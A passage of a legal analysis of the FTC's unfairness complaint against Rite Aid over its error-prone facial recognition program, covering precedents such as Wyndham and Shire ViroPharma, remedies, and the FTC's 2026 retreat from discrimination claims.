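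Rite Aid could have checked whether its system's accuracy varied by race or gender, but the FTC alleged that it never tested for, monitored or asked about such differences. NIST recommends testing a system before deployment, running large batches of searches on the actual system, and setting the threshold for whichever group has the most false positives. A higher threshold would have reduced false matches for every group, but the system would also have missed more of the people Rite Aid was looking for.

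## Whether the conduct was legally unfair

Congress wrote the current unfairness test into the FTC Act in 1994. Under that test, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC does not have to show that the company intended harm.

Count I faults Rite Aid mainly for not taking precautions, and the closest precedent is a data security case, *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* (2015). Hackers had repeatedly broken into a hotel company's computers and stolen guests' payment details, and the FTC called the company's weak security unfair. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, whose decisions bind federal courts in Pennsylvania, let the case go ahead. It held that a company can be liable for foreseeable harm even when somebody else inflicts it. It also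 described the unfairness test as a cost-benefit analysis that weighs the likely harm to consumers against the cost to consumers of better protection.

### Injuries to customers

According to the FTC, employees who acted on match alerts followed customers, searched them and accused them of shoplifting in front of their children, coworkers or employers. They called the police on some people and kept others from buying medicine, including prescriptions. Employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. Her mother told Rite Aid that she had missed work because the girl was so distraught. The customer who objected to being treated as a thief also wrote, "I feel different from this experience when I walk into a store now."

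Distress alone might not have made the conduct unfair, but a search, a call to the police and a missed prescription are concrete harms. In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the FTC said that emotional harm would not ordinarily make a practice unfair, but that a small harm to many people or a significant risk of concrete harm could count as substantial.

Rite Aid could have disputed how many people it injured. Employees recorded thousands of false positives, but an employee who marked an alert as a "Bad Match" may have dismissed it without approaching anybody. The thousands of occasions on which employees asked people to leave over a match to a nameless enrollment are a better guide, although nobody knows how many of those matches were wrong. If employees made 2,000 such requests and one in ten was a mistake, they turned away innocent customers 200 times. (The error rate is invented.)

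Blaming its staff would have been a weak defense for Rite Aid under *Wyndham*, because the company had more control over its employees than a hotel company has over hackers. Employees often recorded that they had expelled people when the alert's instructions were only to observe. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid knew its employees often broke the rules and did nothing to improve training or oversight.

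The harm was also foreseeable, since some of Rite Aid's instructions told employees to call the police. Yet the FTC alleged that an internal presentation that recommended expanding the program after its pilot listed only one risk, "[m]edia attention and customer acceptance."

### Whether customers could avoid the harm

The alleged secrecy matters most for this part of the test because customers who don't know that a store is scanning their faces can't decide to shop elsewhere. The FTC's May 2023 *Policy Statement of the Federal Trade Commission on Biometric Information* applies this reasoning to businesses that secretly collect biometric information as people enter or move through a store.

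Rite Aid's best defense would have been the signs it said it had posted, which may have warned customers in some stores. But customers would not have learned from a sign about cameras that the system often made mistakes, or that a stranger's blurry picture from another city could get them thrown out. Someone who learned this from a first false match could avoid a second only by staying away from the store, and for a pharmacy customer, having to stay away is part of the injury.

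The FTC would probably have won on this point even without proving that Rite Aid hid the system in every store, because an innocent customer could not inspect the watchlist or remove the enrollment causing the trouble.

### Theft prevention and the cost of safeguards

The FTC barely argued the last part of the unfairness test. It asserted in one sentence of the complaint that benefits to consumers or competition did not outweigh the harms, and it repeated that conclusion in Count I. It did not estimate how much theft or violence the system prevented.

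Rite Aid could have made a serious case that the system benefited customers by keeping out shoplifters and violent offenders. Shoplifting can raise prices, put goods behind locked glass and contribute to store closures, and violent offenders endanger customers as well as staff. But Rite Aid would have needed evidence of these benefits, and its savings from reduced theft would count only to the extent that they reached consumers or helped competition.

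The FTC's best reply is that Count I challenges only the use of facial recognition without reasonable safeguards, so the relevant benefit is whatever consumers gained because Rite Aid skipped those safeguards. That benefit looks small. For example, consumers gained almost nothing from the alerts that the Bronx enrollment generated in Los Angeles. Better pictures might even have helped catch offenders, since Rite Aid employees noted in an internal presentation that high-quality photographs increased the number of hits.

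Other safeguards do involve a trade-off. Suppose the store in the earlier example, with 1,000 visitors and one false alert a day, raises its threshold, which halves false alerts but lowers the share of enrolled people the system catches from 80 to 70 percent. The store avoids 0.5 false alerts a day and misses an extra 0.05 enrolled people (1,000 × 1/2,000 × 0.1), or one for every ten false alerts avoided. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what employees do to the people they stop and how dangerous the missed offenders are. These figures are invented, but a court would have needed real ones to judge the threshold Rite Aid chose.

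In the biometric statement, the FTC said that using a technology with high error rates may be unjustifiable if a more accurate and less risky alternative exists, even if the alternative is less profitable. It also warned businesses not to assume without evidence that a human operator would reduce the risks enough. That warning would have applied to Rite Aid's claim of "meaningful human review."

But the FTC published this guidance almost three years after Rite Aid turned the system off. The company could have argued that nobody had told retailers what testing or training the law required. The FTC could have pointed to its October 2012 report, which recommended that companies using facial recognition give consumers clear notice and choices. The FTC says Rite Aid's program began that same month. The report made recommendations rather than rules, but in *Wyndham* the Third Circuit did not require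 the FTC to specify security measures in advance.

### Rite Aid's reply

Rite Aid publicly defended the system as a limited pilot that had ended before the FTC's investigation. "Limited" is fair as a share of the chain, since Reuters' count of about 200 equipped stores would be about 8 percent of the roughly 2,400 stores Rite Aid had in 2020. The FTC's figures are consistent with that count. The agency said that more than 130 stores received alerts for one enrollment, and it described them as a majority of the stores using the system.

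Calling the program a "pilot" is harder to defend. By the FTC's account, the program ran for nearly eight years under two vendors, and in an internal presentation Rite Aid's staff treated the pilot as an earlier stage. In any case, the unfairness test has no exception for pilots, although a smaller program would normally injure fewer people.

Rite Aid's decision to stop using facial recognition before the investigation doesn't excuse its earlier conduct, but it does raise the question of whether the FTC could bring this case in federal court.

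### The problem of suing over a system already switched off

Section 13(b) covers a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, and the Third Circuit read those words strictly in *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2019). The FTC had accused Shire, a drug company, of flooding the Food and Drug Administration with meritless filings to delay generic versions of Vancocin, an antibiotic. The filings ended in 2012, and the FTC sued nearly five years later. It argued that a past violation and a reasonable likelihood of another were enough. Chief Judge Smith rejected that reading and upheld the dismissal of the case. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2019) noted that the court required conduct that was "existing or impending."

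The FTC's argument against Rite Aid resembles the one that failed against Shire. The FTC had alleged that Shire knew its tactics were profitable and had the incentive and opportunity to repeat them. It made much the same claim about Rite Aid's ability and incentive to resume using facial recognition. The FTC could point out that Rite Aid still ran drugstores, whereas Shire no longer owned Vancocin. But Shire still sold other drugs, and the FTC had named one of them in its complaint against Shire.

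The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid stopped only because press coverage was imminent. That makes its change of heart less convincing, but it doesn't show that the company was about to start again. The FTC further alleged a continuing violation, because Rite Aid had still not produced hundreds of vendor contracts and security assessments that the 2010 order covered. This supports Count II more than Count I, because Section 13(b) authorizes a suit to stop "any such act or practice," which most naturally means one that is happening or about to happen.

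Rite Aid therefore had a good chance of getting Count I dismissed, but a dismissal might not have ended the matter. The FTC can also bring a case before its own administrative judge, and that route covers a company that "has been" breaking the law. The *Shire* court also held that the "about to violate" requirement does not limit a court's jurisdiction. A defendant can waive such a requirement, so Judge Hodge could approve the settlement without deciding whether the FTC had met it.

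A second precedent explains why the FTC did not ask for money over facial recognition. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a case about payday loans, the Supreme Court unanimously held that Section 13(b) does not let courts order companies to repay consumers or give up their profits. It reasoned that the section mentions only injunctions, and that Congress had provided for repayment elsewhere in the Act under stricter conditions. These include a time limit, which generally gives the FTC three years to begin proceedings. By December 2023, more than three years had passed since Rite Aid shut down the system. The FTC could have sought civil penalties for violations of the 2010 order, but that order concerned data security, and the penalties would not have compensated customers whom the system misidentified.

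### Whether this was a discrimination case

Neither count of the complaint charges discrimination. Count I concerns the risk that false positives posed to customers in general, and the allegations about race and gender serve as supporting evidence. Some lawyers still described the case as a bias claim, including Baker Botts in *FTC Order Settling AI Bias Claim Outlines Some Baseline Best Practices*, which quotes FTC Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya calling the order a "strong baseline for what an algorithmic fairness program should look like."

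The FTC charged discrimination as an unfair practice in other cases. It first did so in October 2022, when it accused Passport Automotive, a car dealer, of imposing higher costs on Black and Latino customers than on similar White customers. It brought similar counts against two other companies in October 2023 and January 2024, shortly before and after it sued Rite Aid. The same three commissioners were in office throughout those months, which suggests that they deliberately left such a count out of the Rite Aid complaint. They may have done so partly because the bias data was weak.

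In *Unfair Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas had argued in detail that the FTC should use its unfairness power against discriminatory AI. They wrote that discrimination law leaves gaps because it mostly covers particular areas, such as jobs, housing and credit, and often can't reach companies that sell biased software. The FTC can act against both vendors and users in almost any industry. They proposed that it follow its approach to data security and ask whether a company took reasonable steps to find and reduce discriminatory harm.

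Federal discrimination law gave Rite Aid's customers limited protection. The main federal law on discrimination in public places covers hotels, restaurants and theaters, but generally not shops. Another federal law forbids racial discrimination in contracts, including purchases, but a customer must prove that it was intentional. The unfairness test applies to shops and does not require proof of intent. Count I also closely follows the model of the FTC's data security cases, since it is based on a failure to take reasonable precautions.

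### The FTC's change of position in 2026

On 7 August 2026, the FTC rejected this use of its power. In the *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*, approved by a vote of 2–0, it said it would no longer bring disparate-impact claims under any law, or discrimination claims of any kind under Section 5. A disparate-impact claim challenges a neutral policy for burdening one group more than others, and it does not require proof of intent.

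The FTC's main argument is that Section 5 does not mention discrimination, list protected groups or say when a company may justify unequal results, as civil rights laws usually do. Congress gave the FTC power over unfair practices in 1938, decades before it passed the laws whose gaps that power was supposed to fill. The FTC also cited a 2023 ruling by a federal court in Texas against the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which had claimed a similar power under nearly identical wording. The CFPB dropped its appeal in April 2025, according to Consumer Finance Monitor.

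The FTC added an objection of principle, following President Trump's April 2025 executive order. It argued that companies can protect themselves from disparate-impact claims only by balancing results by race, which would itself be discriminatory. It also criticized investigators who infer race from surnames and addresses. The Rite Aid complaint relied on similar stand-ins, using neighborhoods for race and first names for gender.

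Another of the FTC's arguments is stronger against the car dealer cases than against the Rite Aid complaint. The FTC said its former commissioners had treated the unequal prices themselves as the unfair practice, without identifying an objectionable policy behind them. In Count I of the Rite Aid complaint, the FTC did identify such a policy, which was acting against customers based on alerts from a system that Rite Aid had neither tested nor monitored.

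Critics say the FTC is giving up a tool it needs for AI. Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice* argues that most algorithms are not designed to discriminate but reflect their data and their makers' choices, so a rule that requires intent would miss much of the harm. This is a strong practical argument, but it doesn't show that Section 5 gives the FTC power over unintentional discrimination. The critics' legal argument is stronger under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which does prohibit discrimination. According to American Banker's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, former FTC chair Lina Khan said in 2024 that every court to face the question had accepted disparate-impact claims under that law. The current FTC disputes that reading, but the credit law would not have helped Rite Aid's customers even if Khan is right.

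### What the FTC could still allege

The FTC did not mention Rite Aid in its 2026 statement, and it left the case out when it listed its earlier complaints with "unfair discrimination" counts. At the same time, it announced changes to past settlements in three car dealer cases: Napleton, Passport and Coulter.

Most of the Rite Aid complaint would survive the new policy. Count II would not change. Without its allegations about race and gender, Count I would still include allegations of untested software, poor images, untrained employees, ignored errors and injured customers. Those are ordinary consumer protection claims, and the FTC said it would keep enforcing Section 5 as a consumer protection law.

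The FTC would have the most trouble keeping the allegation that Rite Aid's preference for "urban" stores exposed minority neighborhoods to more scanning, because it concerns a neutral policy with unequal effects, not whether the system made mistakes. It is less clear whether the FTC could keep the allegation that Rite Aid never checked whether its software was less accurate for some groups. The FTC could no longer present unequal accuracy as a violation in itself, but it could still argue that a company that ignores a known cause of false matches is failing to protect the customers it misidentifies.

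A new case might face a different obstacle because, under the Trump administration, the FTC has instructions to avoid theories of liability that "unduly burden AI innovation." According to JD Supra's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards*, the FTC has already reversed an order against Rytr, whose AI service could write reviews and testimonials. A retailer could argue that requiring accuracy tests also burdens innovation unduly, although Rytr's case concerned false reviews, not mistaken accusations against shoppers.

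The 2023 biometric statement appears to remain in place. The FTC's web page for it, *Policy Statement on Biometric Information and Section 5 of the FTC Act*, carried no withdrawal notice in January 2026, and the August statement does not mention it. The FTC does formally withdraw guidance it no longer wants, as it did in September 2026 when it rescinded a 2021 statement on health apps, according to MLex's *US FTC withdraws Health Breach Notification Rule policy statement* (2026). Neither the biometric statement nor the August statement binds the FTC, so a later commission could reverse course again without new legislation.

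In the biometric statement, the FTC said that some discriminatory practices can be unfair, citing the Passport case. That position now conflicts with FTC policy. But the statement also said, relying on older cases, that a practice need not be equally dangerous to everyone to be unfair. Its example was a 1973 complaint against Philip Morris for distributing sample razor blades in home-delivered newspapers. The blades were a particular hazard to young children, and the FTC did not need a theory of age discrimination to object to them. By the same reasoning, the FTC could use evidence that a system misidentified Black women more often to show that a store's precautions were inadequate for the customers most at risk.
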